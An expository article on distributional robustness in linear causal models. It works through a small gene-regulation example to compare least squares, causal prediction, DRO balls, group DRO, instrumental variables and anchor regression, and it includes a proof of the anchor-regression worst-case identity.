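# Distributional robustness under bounded interventions in regression and causal models

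## Background: prediction when the system behind the data is disturbed

A regression model predicts an outcome from measured quantities called covariates. People who fit such models normally assume that future data will come from the same source as the training data. This assumption often fails, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a laboratory changes a reagent. Distributional robustness is the study of predictors whose error stays acceptable when the distribution of the data changes. One branch describes the change as an intervention of limited size on a causal system. Its methods lie between ordinary least squares, which allows for no disturbance beyond those already in the training data, and causal prediction, which guards against disturbances of any size.

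### A small causal system

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, work through a small one. Let X be the activity of a gene, Y the activity of a second gene that X regulates, and H the activity of a third gene that regulates both and that nobody has measured. H is then a hidden confounder, an unobserved variable that influences both the covariate and the outcome. One more variable, A, records which of two experimental batches a sample came from. It is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and nothing else in the system influences it. The equations are

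- H = ε_H
- X = A + H + ε_X
- Y = X + 2H + ε_Y

where the three ε are independent noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1. The equations run from right to left. If an experimenter adds one unit to X, Y rises by one unit; if she adds one unit to Y, X stays where it was.

The causal coefficient of X is its coefficient in the equation for Y, which is 1. Least squares instead gives a slope of 5/3, about 1.67, because X has variance 3 and its covariance with Y is 5. Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020), in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, give the general formula for the gap, Cov(X)⁻¹ Cov(X, H) δ, where δ is the effect of H on the outcome. Here the gap is 1/3 × 1 × 2 = 2/3. They also show that it shrinks when H influences very many covariates at once. The extra 2/3 improves prediction on undisturbed data, because a sample with high X probably has high H, which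 raises Y. When someone disturbs X, it becomes a less reliable indicator of H, and the extra 2/3 can make predictions worse.

An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. A do-intervention, do(X := x), deletes the equation for X and fixes X at the value x, so H no longer influences X. A shift intervention keeps the equation and adds a value to it. In the gene system the equation becomes X = t + H + ε_X, with a fixed shift t in place of the random A. The shift also affects Y but leaves the confounding unchanged. A noise intervention changes the distribution of the noise terms, including their variances and covariances. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, use noise interventions and let the noise terms of X and Y be correlated, so that H need not appear in the equations. Shifts and noise changes can have similar effects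 on the squared error of a linear predictor. For example, adding t² to the variance of ε_X increases the expected squared error by exactly as much as shifting X by t.

### The minimax problem

Nobody knows in advance which intervention will come. The minimax approach is to fix a set 𝒫 of possible distributions and choose the coefficients b whose largest expected squared error over the set is smallest:

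min over b of max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[(Y − Xᵀb)²]

E_P is the expectation under the distribution P, and X and b are vectors when there are several covariates. The inner maximum is the worst-case risk over a set of disturbances, called the robustness set. The answer depends on this set.

In the gene system one can write everything out. After a shift of X by t, the predictor bX has expected squared error

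(b − 1)²(t² + 1) + (3 − b)² + 1

The shift enters only through the first term, which vanishes at b = 1. Four slopes give these errors:

| Slope b | t = 0 | t = ±1 | t = ±√5 (about 2.24) | t = ±4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 19.00 |
| 5/3 (least squares) | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 10.33 |
| 9/7 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 5.33 |
| 1 (causal) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

If the robustness set holds only the training distribution, the minimax problem is the least-squares problem, and 5/3 is optimal by definition. The same slope is optimal over all shifts with t² ≤ 1 because the training data mix shifts of +1 and −1, as Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out. If the set holds shifts of every size, any slope other than the causal coefficient, 1, has unlimited worst-case risk. For a bound t² ≤ τ² between these extremes, the solution is b = 1 + 2/(τ² + 2), which gives 9/7 for τ² =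 5. Jakobsen and Peters (2020), in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, describe least squares and the causal coefficient as the end points of a spectrum of estimators, each optimal for its own class of distributions.

### When the causal coefficients are optimal

The causal end of the spectrum has a general theory. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, start from environments, which are groups of observations collected under the same conditions, such as one hospital or one gene knockdown. They call a subset of the covariates invariant if the conditional distribution of Y given that subset is the same in every environment. They proved for the linear case that regression on an invariant subset minimises the worst-case risk over all distributions that share this conditional distribution. This is because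 the regression has the same error under all these distributions, and some of them make the remaining covariates useless for predicting Y, so that no predictor does better than regression on the subset.

The direct causes of Y form such a subset if the interventions do not change the equation for Y and there are no hidden confounders. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces this observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943.

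Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, proved that in a linear model with hidden confounders, the causal coefficients are the unique minimax solution if the interventions produce unlimited variation in every direction of the covariates, as unlimited shifts do. They also proved that a single intervention that makes X independent of the hidden confounders H is enough for the causal solution to be a minimax solution, however weak that intervention is. In the gene system, the prediction bX is 0 under do(X := 0) whatever b is, so every slope has error 5. The causal slope has error 5 under all interventions on X. Once do(X := 0) is in the set, therefore, no slope can have a worst-case error below 5, and the causal slope attains it. Bounding the size of the disturbance allows a lower worst-case error than the causal slope's only if the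 interventions leave the confounding in place, as shifts do.

The discussion so far covers only disturbances of the covariates. If H is shifted by t instead, the error of the causal slope grows as 4t² and that of least squares as (16/9)t², so causal prediction is less robust than least squares. In an example with a disturbed confounder, Rothenhäusler and colleagues found that the direct causal effect predicted worse than least squares at every shift size they plotted. A causal model with hidden confounders is therefore not robust to every intervention.

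### Why the set should be bounded

Even where the causal coefficients protect against shifts, they are less accurate on the training distribution. In the gene system, the causal slope has a training error of 5, about 36% more than the 3.67 for least squares, and it has the smaller error only for shifts beyond |t| = 2. Most real disturbances are limited in size. A new batch of reagent, for example, is not expected to change a gene's activity a thousandfold, and a predictor that protects against such a change is less accurate under ordinary conditions. The slope 9/7 has a smaller error than the causal slope for all shifts up to |t| = √12, about 3.46, which is well beyond the √5 for which it is optimal.

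Experiments with more complicated models follow the same pattern. In *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (2025), the worst-case error of an ordinary regressor rose quickly as the interventions got stronger, while a causal regressor's stayed flat. The ordinary regressor could still be close to optimal when the shifts were mild.

Christiansen and colleagues proved that a minimax solution never has a larger worst-case risk than the causal function as long as the true interventions belong to the assumed set. If they fall outside it, the minimax solution can do worse, as the slope 9/7 does at t = 4. Training data cannot show whether the assumed set contains the true interventions. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues can test invariance across the training environments, but they must assume that it also holds in the next one, and they doubt that anyone can prove anything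 useful about unseen environments without an assumption of this kind. Training error is also a poor guide. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) gives an example in which a selection rule picks the predictor with the lower training error, but its worst-case error is 3/4 when 2/3 was attainable.

### Balls of distributions and worst groups

One can also define the robustness set without a causal model, as is usual in distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the field to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock to order when one knows only the mean and variance of demand. A common modern choice is a ball containing all distributions within some distance of the training distribution, where the radius sets how much change to allow.

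Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measure the distance by an f-divergence, which averages a convex function of the ratio between the two probability densities. Such a ball contains only reweighted versions of the training distribution, so rare cases can become common but values that never occurred cannot appear. They show that minimising the worst-case loss over the ball amounts to minimising the loss in the tail, on the hardest cases. The method has the advantage of needing no equations, environments or causal knowledge. They leave open how to choose the divergence and the radius.

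Shen and colleagues object that the ball must extend equally far in every direction to reach a test distribution that lies far off in one, which can make the resulting predictor much too cautious. In the gene system the ball fails in a different way. Suppose A were normally distributed instead of ±1. Then the prediction error Y − bX is normal with mean zero for every slope b, and two slopes differ only in the scale of their errors. The slope with the smallest average squared error also has the smallest tail, so the ball gives a slope of 5/3 whatever its radius. A larger radius only raises the bound on the error.

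Balls in the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass has to move, do allow new values. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) gives bounds in which a larger radius covers more of the shift but adds a larger penalty. Allowing new values does not, however, supply the causal structure. Rothenhäusler and colleagues recall a textbook case in which the test covariates carry independent measurement errors with variance up to some bound γ. The minimax solution is then ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero. With γ = 5, the gene system's slope becomes 5/8, below even the causal coefficient, whereas shifts with t² ≤ 5 lead to 9/7. The changes in X are of similar size, but only the shift passes on to Y, and telling the two apart requires a model of the system.

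In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) use group DRO, which instead takes the worst case over all mixtures of the groups in the training data. A single group always attains this worst case, so the method minimises the largest group error. It requires a group label for every training example, and its guarantee covers only mixtures of the observed groups. In the gene system, the two batches have equal errors at every slope, and group DRO again returns 5/3. Only the linear causal model justifies extending the guarantee from the observed shifts of ±1 to shifts of ±√5.

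Group DRO also responds to the total error in a group, which can be large just because the group's outcomes are noisy. Londschien (2026) objects in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* that group DRO then favours noisy environments, which makes the estimates more variable without making them more robust.

Both approaches have had mixed results. Sagawa and colleagues trained image classifiers to recognise hair colour in celebrity photographs, where blond men were the rarest group. With standard settings, group DRO and ordinary training had the same worst-group accuracy, 41.1%, because a large network can fit every group's training data perfectly, which leaves no training error to trade between groups. With a strong penalty on the size of the weights, group DRO reached 86.7%, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty.

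*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports small gains from divergence balls on five tabular benchmarks. An ordinary neural network averaged 44.7% accuracy on the worst group, while three kinds of ball gave 43.2%, 45.6% and 47.8%. All three lowered mean accuracy by two to three points. The benchmarks are classification tasks with shifting subpopulations, so these results are weak evidence of how well the balls would work under interventions on a regression system.

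### Instrumental variables

The causal coefficient is useful only if it can be estimated, and the hidden confounder H makes that difficult. The classical remedy is to use an instrumental variable, an observed variable that influences X, is independent of the hidden confounders and the noise, and affects Y only through X. In the gene system, A is such a variable. Since A is independent of 2H + ε_Y, its covariance with Y equals the causal coefficient times its covariance with X. Dividing the covariance with Y by the covariance with X therefore gives the causal coefficient, 1/1 = 1.

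Two-stage least squares extends this to several covariates and instruments. The analyst first regresses the covariates on the instruments. The fitted values contain only the variation that the instruments caused, and she then regresses Y on them. In the population, this is the same as choosing b to minimize the part of the prediction error Y − Xᵀb that a linear function of the instruments explains.

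The conditions are demanding. If the batch also had a direct effect of size c on Y, the ratio would be 1 + c, and the error could not be detected from this small data set. The instruments must also move the covariates in enough different directions. Otherwise the causal coefficients are not identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the training data does not determine them uniquely. Shen and colleagues note that when the instruments are environment labels, there must be more environments than covariates, so a model with twenty genes needs at least twenty-one environments. Jakobsen and Peters cite a 1971 result by Joseph Kadane that, in small samples, two-stage least squares can have a larger mean squared error than ordinary least squares, even though only two-stage least squares converges to the causal coefficients.

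### When one covariance matrix is no larger than another

With one covariate, "a shift of bounded size" means t² ≤ τ². With several variables, the bound has to cover every direction, so researchers write it as an inequality between matrices. For two covariance matrices S and T, S ⪯ T means that T − S is positive semidefinite, i.e. uᵀSu ≤ uᵀTu for every vector u. Since uᵀSu is the variance of the sum of the variables weighted by u, this means that no weighted sum varies more under S than under T. Many pairs of matrices are not comparable; for example, if S has variances 4 and 1 and T has variances 1 and 4, neither S ⪯ T nor T ⪯ S holds.

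For a fixed shift vector v, the matrix vvᵀ replaces the covariance, and the condition vvᵀ ⪯ T confines v to an ellipsoid. For example, if T has variances 4 and 1 and no covariance, the shifts (2, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the boundary. The shift (2, 1) lies outside, although each entry is within its own limit, because with weights u = (1, 2), (uᵀv)² = 16 exceeds uᵀTu = 8. If T has no variance in some direction, v can have no component in that direction.

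The same notation covers random shifts, with the average E[vvᵀ] in place of vvᵀ. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) uses it to state the guarantee of anchor regression, a method that bounds future shifts by a multiple γ of those in the training data. In the gene system, the training shifts are (A, 0, 0) in the order X, Y, H. Their second-moment matrix has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The shifts "no larger than γ times" that matrix are exactly those that shift only X, by some t with t² ≤ γ.

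## Anchor regression and bounded mean shifts

An analyst often knows which batch, hospital or year each observation in her training data came from, but rarely how the shifts in the data arose. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call such a variable an anchor if it causes differences between parts of the data and no other variable in the system influences it. Anchor regression is least squares with an extra penalty on the part of the prediction errors that the anchors explain. The weight of the penalty sets the size of the shifts against which the fitted model is optimal.

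### The linear model with anchors

The model stacks the covariates X, the outcome Y and the hidden variables H in one vector:

(X, Y, H) = B (X, Y, H) + ε + M A

The matrix B contains the direct effects of X, Y and H on one another, and ε contains a mean-zero noise term for each variable. The shift matrix M contains the direct effects of the anchors A. All variables have mean zero in the training data. In the gene system of the previous section, the batch acts on X alone, so M is the column (1, 0, 0). The row of B for Y is (1, 0, 2).

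If the matrix I − B is invertible, where I is the identity matrix, the equations have exactly one solution:

(X, Y, H) = (I − B)⁻¹ (ε + M A)

This always holds when no variable influences itself through a loop. The model also allows loops, such as two genes that regulate each other, and the solution then describes the system's equilibrium. A shift intervention replaces MA with a vector v and leaves B and the noise distribution unchanged. Since A has mean zero, v = 0 corresponds to the average training condition.

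Unlike an instrumental variable, which may act only on X, an anchor may act on X, Y, H or any combination of them. With one covariate X, one hidden variable H and one anchor A, there are nine possible arrows, six among X, Y and H and three out of A. Rothenhäusler and colleagues include all 2⁹ = 512 resulting graphs in their model class.

### The objective and its limits

Write r = Y − Xᵀb for the prediction error of a coefficient vector b. The projected residual P_A r is the part of r that a linear function of the anchors explains:

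P_A r = Aᵀ E[AAᵀ]⁻¹ E[A r]

Anchor regression with penalty weight γ chooses the b that minimises

E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ E[(P_A r)²]

When the anchors are environment labels, the projected residual is the mean error in each environment. Londschien writes the objective for this case as the average error variance within environments plus γ times the average squared mean error. If predictions are too high on average in one hospital and too low in another, the squares of those mean errors are multiplied by γ, while the variance of the errors among patients at the same hospital has weight one.

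The two parts of r are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up to E[r²]. With γ = 1, the objective is therefore the ordinary squared error, and anchor regression is least squares. With γ = 0, the objective includes only the part of r that the anchors do not explain. Regressing X and Y on the anchors, and then regressing the residuals of Y on those of X, gives the same coefficients. This is called partialling out. Bühlmann and Ćevid point out that it amounts to using A as an additional covariate, and that a large γ does the opposite. As γ grows without limit, the penalty forces the projected residual towards its minimum, and the solution approaches two-stage least squares if that has a unique solution.

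Often, many coefficient vectors make the projected residual exactly zero, as happens with three environments and twenty genes. As γ goes to infinity, anchor regression then converges to the one with the smallest training error. For any finite γ above zero, the solution is unique as long as no covariate is a linear combination of the others, so the method gives an answer even when the causal coefficients can't be identified from the data.

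### Why the objective is a worst-case risk

The central result of Rothenhäusler and colleagues is an identity. For every coefficient vector b,

E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ E[(P_A r)²] = sup over v in C_γ of E_v[r²]

where E_v is the expectation under the shift v and the robustness set is

C_γ = {v : vvᵀ ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ}

The left side depends only on the training distribution of X, Y and A. The right side is the worst-case risk over all shifts whose size in every direction is at most √γ times the root-mean-square training shift in that direction. The short proof here follows Londschien's.

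**The error is linear in noise and shift.** The prediction error is the combination (−b, 1, 0) of the vector (X, Y, H). Inserting the solution of the model gives

r = wᵀ(ε + M A) in the training data, and r = wᵀ(ε + v) under a shift

with w = ((I − B)⁻¹)ᵀ (−b, 1, 0). Each entry of w is the amount by which a unit disturbance of one equation changes the prediction error after it has spread through the system. In the gene system w = (1 − b, 1, 3 − b). The last entry is 3 − b because one unit of H raises Y by 2 directly and by 1 through X, while it raises the prediction by b.

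Projecting the residual r onto the anchors A separates its two parts. The noise ε is uncorrelated with A, so no linear function of A explains any of wᵀε. The projection P_A r is therefore wᵀMA, and the remainder r − P_A r is wᵀε.

**The cross term drops out.** For a fixed shift v,

E_v[r²] = E[(wᵀε)²] + 2 (wᵀv) E[wᵀε] + (wᵀv)²

The middle term is zero because the noise has mean zero. The first term equals E[(r − P_A r)²], the same as in training, so only (wᵀv)² depends on the shift.

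**The set bounds the last term.** Let K = γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ. For any v in the set,

(wᵀv)² = wᵀvvᵀw ≤ wᵀKw = γ E[(wᵀMA)²] = γ E[(P_A r)²]

The worst-case risk is therefore no larger than the objective.

**One shift reaches the bound.** Take v* = Kw / √(wᵀKw). Then (wᵀv*)² = wᵀKw, as large as the bound permits. It remains to check that v* belongs to the set. For any vector u, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

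(uᵀv*)² = (uᵀKw)² / (wᵀKw) ≤ uᵀKu

which is what v*v*ᵀ ⪯ K means. If wᵀKw = 0, no shift in the set changes the error at all, and v = 0 serves as the worst case. The two sides are equal, which completes the proof.

Because the identity holds for every b, it also gives the worst-case risk of predictors fitted by other methods. An analyst can take any published linear model, compute its projected residual on her own data and calculate its worst-case risk for each γ, without estimating B, M or H.

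Rothenhäusler and colleagues extend the identity to random shifts that are uncorrelated with the noise and satisfy E[vvᵀ] ⪯ K. One such shift is a fresh draw of the training shift multiplied by √γ. Its second-moment matrix is exactly K, so it attains the worst case for every b at once. Anchor regression with γ = 5 is therefore the same as least squares in a hypothetical population whose shifts are √5 times as large as in the training data and whose noise is unchanged.

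### The gene system worked through

In the gene system the prediction error of slope b is

r = (1 − b)A + (1 − b)ε_X + (3 − b)ε_H + ε_Y

The batch explains the first term, whose mean square is (1 − b)². The objective is

(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + γ(1 − b)²

Setting its derivative to zero gives (3 − b) = (1 + γ)(b − 1), and hence the minimax slope of the previous section, with γ in the place of τ²:

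b = 1 + 2/(2 + γ)

Under a shift of X by t, the error is the unexplained variance plus t² times the mean squared projected residual. In the table, the first two numerical columns after the slope therefore determine all the others. The shift of 1.8 comes from the first plot by Rothenhäusler and colleagues.

| Penalty weight γ | Slope | Variance not explained by A (error at t = 0) | Mean squared projected residual | Error at t = 1.8 | Error at t = √5 | Error at t = 4 |
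|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (partialling out) | 2 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 6.24 | 8.00 | 19.00 |
| 1 (least squares) | 5/3 | 3.22 | 0.44 | 4.66 | 5.44 | 10.33 |
| 5 | 9/7 | 4.02 | 0.08 | 4.28 | 4.43 | 5.33 |
| ∞ (two-stage least squares) | 1 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

For γ = 5 the objective is 4.02 + 5 × 0.0816 = 4.43, which equals the error at t = √5, as the identity implies. The penalty reduces the projected residual to less than a fifth of its least-squares value but raises the error by a quarter when no shift occurs.

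Here, γ does not have to be exact to be useful. At t = 1.8, the best possible slope comes from γ = 1.8² = 3.24 and has an error of 4.24. Using γ = 5 instead raises the error by only 0.05. Every γ between 1 and about 18.7 has a lower error at this shift than partialling out, least squares and the causal slope.

In this system, the causal slope overtakes anchor regression at t² = 2(γ + 1), which for γ = 5 is the |t| = √12 found earlier. The crossing always lies beyond the guaranteed range |t| ≤ √γ, by a factor of at least √2. Choosing the causal slope for its robustness therefore makes sense only if one expects shifts well outside the range that a given γ covers.

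The penalty weight γ is relative to the size of the shifts in the training data. Suppose a second laboratory studies the same genes, but its batches shift X by ±3. Its least-squares slope is 13/11, about 1.18, compared with 1.67 in the first laboratory. In the second laboratory, γ = 5 covers shifts up to √45, about 6.7, and the analyst would need γ = 5/9 to get the slope 9/7. The end points of the path are the same for both laboratories, with a slope of 2 from partialling out and 1 as γ grows without bound. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove more generally that new data give the same limiting coefficients if the shifts stay within the directions that M spans, whatever their size, and the noise covariance changes at most by a constant factor. The theorem requires that some b makes the projected residual zero.

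### When the anchors act on the outcome or the hidden confounder

So far the batch has been a valid instrument, and the limit of anchor regression has been the causal slope. The proof doesn't require a valid instrument, so it holds for any M, including one with nonzero entries for Y and H. But M determines which shifts the guarantee covers, and therefore how anchor regression relates to the causal coefficients.

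Two versions of the gene system, both with normal noise, have exactly the same distribution of A, X and Y. In the first, the batch also adds 0.5 A directly to Y, and everything else is as before, including the causal slope of 1. In the second, the batch acts only on X, but the causal slope is 1.5, the coefficient of H in the equation for Y is 1 and ε_Y has variance 2.5. The causal slope is therefore not identifiable from these variables, however much data an analyst has.

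Anchor regression gives the slope 1.5 + 1/(2 + γ) and the same worst-case risk in both systems, but the risk covers different disturbances. In the second system, the set contains shifts of X alone. In the first, it contains shifts that move X by some amount and Y directly by half that amount. Under these combined shifts of size t in X, the slope 1.5 has a constant error of 3.5, while the causal slope 1 has an error of 5 + 0.25t², which is larger even when t = 0. If a shift moves X alone in the first system, the error of the slope 1.5 grows by 0.25t². The analyst can compute the worst-case risk correctly from the data but cannot identify the disturbances it covers. Unless she knows where the batch acts, she can only claim protection against stronger versions of past batch shifts.

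An even simpler case reverses the arrow between the two variables. Let Y = A + ε_Y and X = Y + ε_X, with unit variances. X has no effect on Y, so its causal coefficient is 0. Anchor regression gives b = (1 + γ)/(2 + γ), which rises from 1/2 at γ = 0 toward 1 as γ grows. After a shift of Y by t, the slope 1 has error 1 and the causal coefficient has error 1 + t². X shifts along with Y, so a predictor with slope 1 tracks the shift perfectly, while the causal predictor does not use X at all.

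The example in which Rothenhäusler and colleagues disturb the hidden confounder, mentioned in the previous section, has the anchor in the equation for H:

- H = A + ε_H
- X = H + ε_X
- Y = X + 2H + ε_Y

The vector w is still (1 − b, 1, 3 − b), since the effects among X, Y and H have not changed. The projected residual is now (3 − b)A, and minimising the objective gives

b = 3 − 2/(2 + γ)

The slope is 2 for partialling out, 7/3 for least squares, 19/7 (about 2.71) for γ = 5, and 3 as γ → ∞. Increasing γ therefore moves the slope further from the causal value of 1. An extra unit of H raises X by 1 and Y by 3, so a predictor robust to shifts in H must raise its prediction of Y by 3 when X rises by 1.

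Because of a symmetry in the example, these four slopes have the same errors under a shift of H by t as in the table above. The causal slope has an error of 5 + 4t², which is 17.96 at t = 1.8, 25 at t = √5 and 69 at t = 4, compared with 4.28, 4.43 and 5.33 for γ = 5. The penalty still increases the error for small shifts, so partialling out beats γ = 5 up to |t| of about 1.05, and least squares beats it up to about 1.48.

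Bühlmann and Ćevid call the limiting coefficients "diluted causal" parameters. If some b brings the projected residual to zero, the distribution of the prediction error under the limiting coefficients is the same for every shift in the directions of M, as it is under the causal coefficients. Unlike the causal coefficients, the limiting coefficients do not give the effect on Y of changing X.

### Directions that the anchors miss

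The set C_γ contains only shifts that are linear combinations of the columns of M, and raising γ never adds a direction. Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with a system of two covariates and one hidden confounder. One anchor adds 1 to the first covariate and 2 to the confounder for every unit. A second anchor adds 1 to the first covariate only. For γ = 1 the set is an ellipse,

(v₁ − v₄/2)² + v₄²/4 ≤ 1

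where v₁ is the shift of the first covariate and v₄ that of the confounder. As γ grows, the ellipse eventually contains every combination of the two.

Without the second anchor, the ellipse becomes a line segment on which the confounder shifts exactly twice as much as the covariate. A shift of the covariate alone lies outside this segment, no matter how small the shift or how large the penalty weight.

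Including more anchors protects against shifts in more directions, but Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that anchors for shifts that never occur make the predictor too conservative. If a second anchor of unit variance acts on H in the gene system, the penalty becomes γ times (1 − b)² + (3 − b)². This penalty is smallest at b = 2, and anchor regression returns that slope for every γ. The slope is optimal for the larger minimax problem, which includes shifts in H. But if future shifts affect only X, the error at t = √5 is 8.00, compared with 4.43 using the first anchor alone with γ = 5.

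Some shifts do not affect the covariates. If the batch in the gene system acts on Y alone, the projected residual is A for every slope, so the penalty is constant and anchor regression returns the partialling-out slope, 2, for every γ. Its worst-case risk is 3 + γ, and no linear predictor based on X can do better. The guarantee remains exact, but it is not useful for large shifts because the risk grows without bound as γ increases.

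An analyst can check whether some b makes the projected residual zero, which happens if and only if the covariances of the anchors with Y are a linear combination of their covariances with the covariates. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this the projectability condition and state it as the requirement that appending Cov(A, Y) to the matrix Cov(A, X) does not raise its rank. The condition holds if Cov(A, X) has full rank and there are no more anchors than covariates. If it fails, every predictor's worst-case risk grows without limit as γ grows, and the limiting coefficients are those for which it grows most slowly.

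### When all penalty weights give the same answer

Anchor regression can return the same coefficients for every γ, a property Rothenhäusler and colleagues call anchor stability. They prove that it holds whenever partialling out (γ = 0) and the limit γ → ∞ give the same coefficients. Under the projectability condition, the error is then constant over all shifts in the directions of M, and least squares on the shifted data would give the same coefficients. In the gene system this happens if H has no effect on Y. Every γ then gives a slope of 1, so the robust coefficients predict unshifted data as well as least squares does.

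Such agreement is also evidence about causes. In a system without loops, where every covariate has an anchor acting on it and the projectability condition holds, anchor-stable coefficients are the causal effects of X on Y. The theorem also assumes that partial correlations vanish only where the causal graph implies it, and the causal conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose the batch in the gene system adds 1 × A directly to Y. Partialling out the batch gives a slope of 2, and so does the limit, 1 + 1. The coefficients are stable, but the causal slope is 1, because the direct effect of the batch equals the bias from the hidden confounder. An exact match is unlikely, but an approximate one looks the same in a finite sample. The stability of the prediction error doesn't require this assumption, and the slope of 2 has the same error under every shift that this batch could cause.

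### What each assumption does

The identity depends most on linearity. Linearity makes w the same vector for every shift, so the effect of a large shift is a multiple of the effect of a small one. This is why the guarantee can extend beyond the observed shifts. Linearity also ensures that a linear function of the anchors captures everything they contribute to the error. Nonlinear versions of the method still use the penalty, but this proof does not apply to them.

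The noise and anchor distributions need only have finite second moments. The anchors may be labels, counts or continuous measurements. Rothenhäusler and colleagues assume normality only for a separate result, in which they interpret the objective as a quantile of the error across anchor values.

Their original theorem assumes that the noise is independent of the anchors and that its components are independent of each other. Londschien shows that it is enough for the noise to have mean zero and be uncorrelated with the anchors, so noise levels may differ between environments. But the right side of the identity uses noise averaged over all environments, so the guarantee does not cover an environment that is noisier than average, even if its shift is inside the set. Suppose ε_Y in the gene system has variance 1.5 in one batch and 0.5 in the other. The average is still 1, so the least-squares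 slope and its worst-case risk of 3.67 over shifts up to ±1 stay the same, but the noisier batch has an error of 4.17.

The zero correlation is justified by the requirement that nothing in the system influences the anchors, which the data cannot confirm. Suppose a laboratory records a score A that depends on H, say A = H plus noise of variance 1, and that the score has no effect on anything. Without the batch, X = H + ε_X. The projected residual is (3 − b)A/2, and a large penalty weight drives the slope from 2 to 3 and the error on undisturbed data from 3 to 5. The analyst accepts this larger error for protection against shifts that the score cannot cause. If all variables are normal, the observed data would have the same distribution in a system where A causes H, and there the protection would be real. Bühlmann and Ćevid describe a practical case of the same mistake, in which an analyst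 uses the leading principal components of X as anchors. The system itself produces these variables, so the guarantee no longer applies.

The theory also assumes that the effects in B stay the same after the disturbance, so it does not cover a mutation that changes how strongly one gene regulates another. It further assumes that the noise keeps its covariance matrix and stays uncorrelated with the shift. If a disturbance makes the noise terms more variable in ways that the anchors never produced, the first term of the error also changes, and no choice of γ in the penalty on mean errors accounts for that change.

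## Fitting anchor regression and choosing the size of shift

Once the analyst has chosen the penalty weight γ, computing the coefficients takes only a few lines of code. Choosing γ is harder because the right value depends on how large future shifts will be, and the training data contain only past shifts.

### The algorithm

Let X now be the matrix of covariates with one row per observation, Y the column of outcomes and A the matrix of anchors. If the anchors are environment labels, A has a 0/1 column for every environment except one. Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend this procedure:

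1. Centre the data by subtracting its mean from every column.
2. Regress the outcome and each covariate on the anchors. The fitted values are ΠY and ΠX, with Π = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ.
3. Multiply the fitted values by √γ and add the residuals back, which gives Ỹ = (I − Π)Y + √γ ΠY and X̃ = (I − Π)X + √γ ΠX.
4. Regress Ỹ on X̃ by least squares.

With environment labels, the fitted value is the environment's mean. Suppose a gene has a mean activity of 1 in one batch, and a sample in that batch has an activity of 1.4. For γ = 5, step 3 moves the mean to 2.24 and the sample to 2.64. The batches move apart while the spread within each batch stays the same, so the transformed data look like data from a laboratory with larger batch effects. The last regression minimises the anchor objective because the two parts of the transformed error, (I − Π)(Y − Xb) and √γ Π(Y − Xb), are orthogonal, so their sums of squares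 add up.

With more covariates than observations, least squares has no unique solution. Rothenhäusler and colleagues then replace step 4 with the lasso, which adds a penalty 2λ Σ|bⱼ| and sets many coefficients to exactly zero. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2026) uses an elastic net, which combines the lasso penalty with a penalty on squared coefficients. The analyst has to choose both γ and λ, which controls how strongly the coefficients shrink.

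### Why the printed p-values are wrong

Any statistics program can run step 4, but Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn against using the standard errors and p-values it prints. The usual formula assumes independent rows whose errors are unrelated to the covariates, and the transformed data violate both assumptions. Step 3 inflates the random error in each batch mean along with the shift, so all rows of a batch share an inflated error. The hidden confounder also leaves the errors correlated with X within batches, and anchor regression only balances this correlation against one of the opposite sign between batches.

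In the gene system of the previous sections, with 1,000 observations and γ = 5, the program would print a standard error of about 0.025, but the estimated slope has a standard deviation of about 0.044 across datasets of this size. As γ grows, the printed value shrinks towards zero while the true standard deviation rises to 0.071, its value for two-stage least squares, so the output increasingly overstates the estimate's precision.

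Londschien proved that the estimate is approximately normal in large samples if the variables have finite fourth moments. Confidence intervals have to use the correct variance, which has a closed form for jointly normal data.

### The k-class estimators of econometrics

The econometrician Henri Theil introduced a family of estimators in 1958 that turns out to contain anchor regression. A k-class estimator with parameter κ minimises

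(1 − κ) × (mean squared error) + κ × (mean squared projected residual)

The K-class estimator with parameter κ is least squares at κ = 0 and two-stage least squares at κ = 1. Anchor regression minimizes the mean squared error plus γ − 1 times the mean squared residual after projection onto the anchors, so for κ below 1 it coincides with the K-class estimator when γ = 1/(1 − κ). For example, γ = 5 corresponds to κ = 0.8. Rothenhäusler and colleagues credit Martin Jakobsen with noticing this equivalence.

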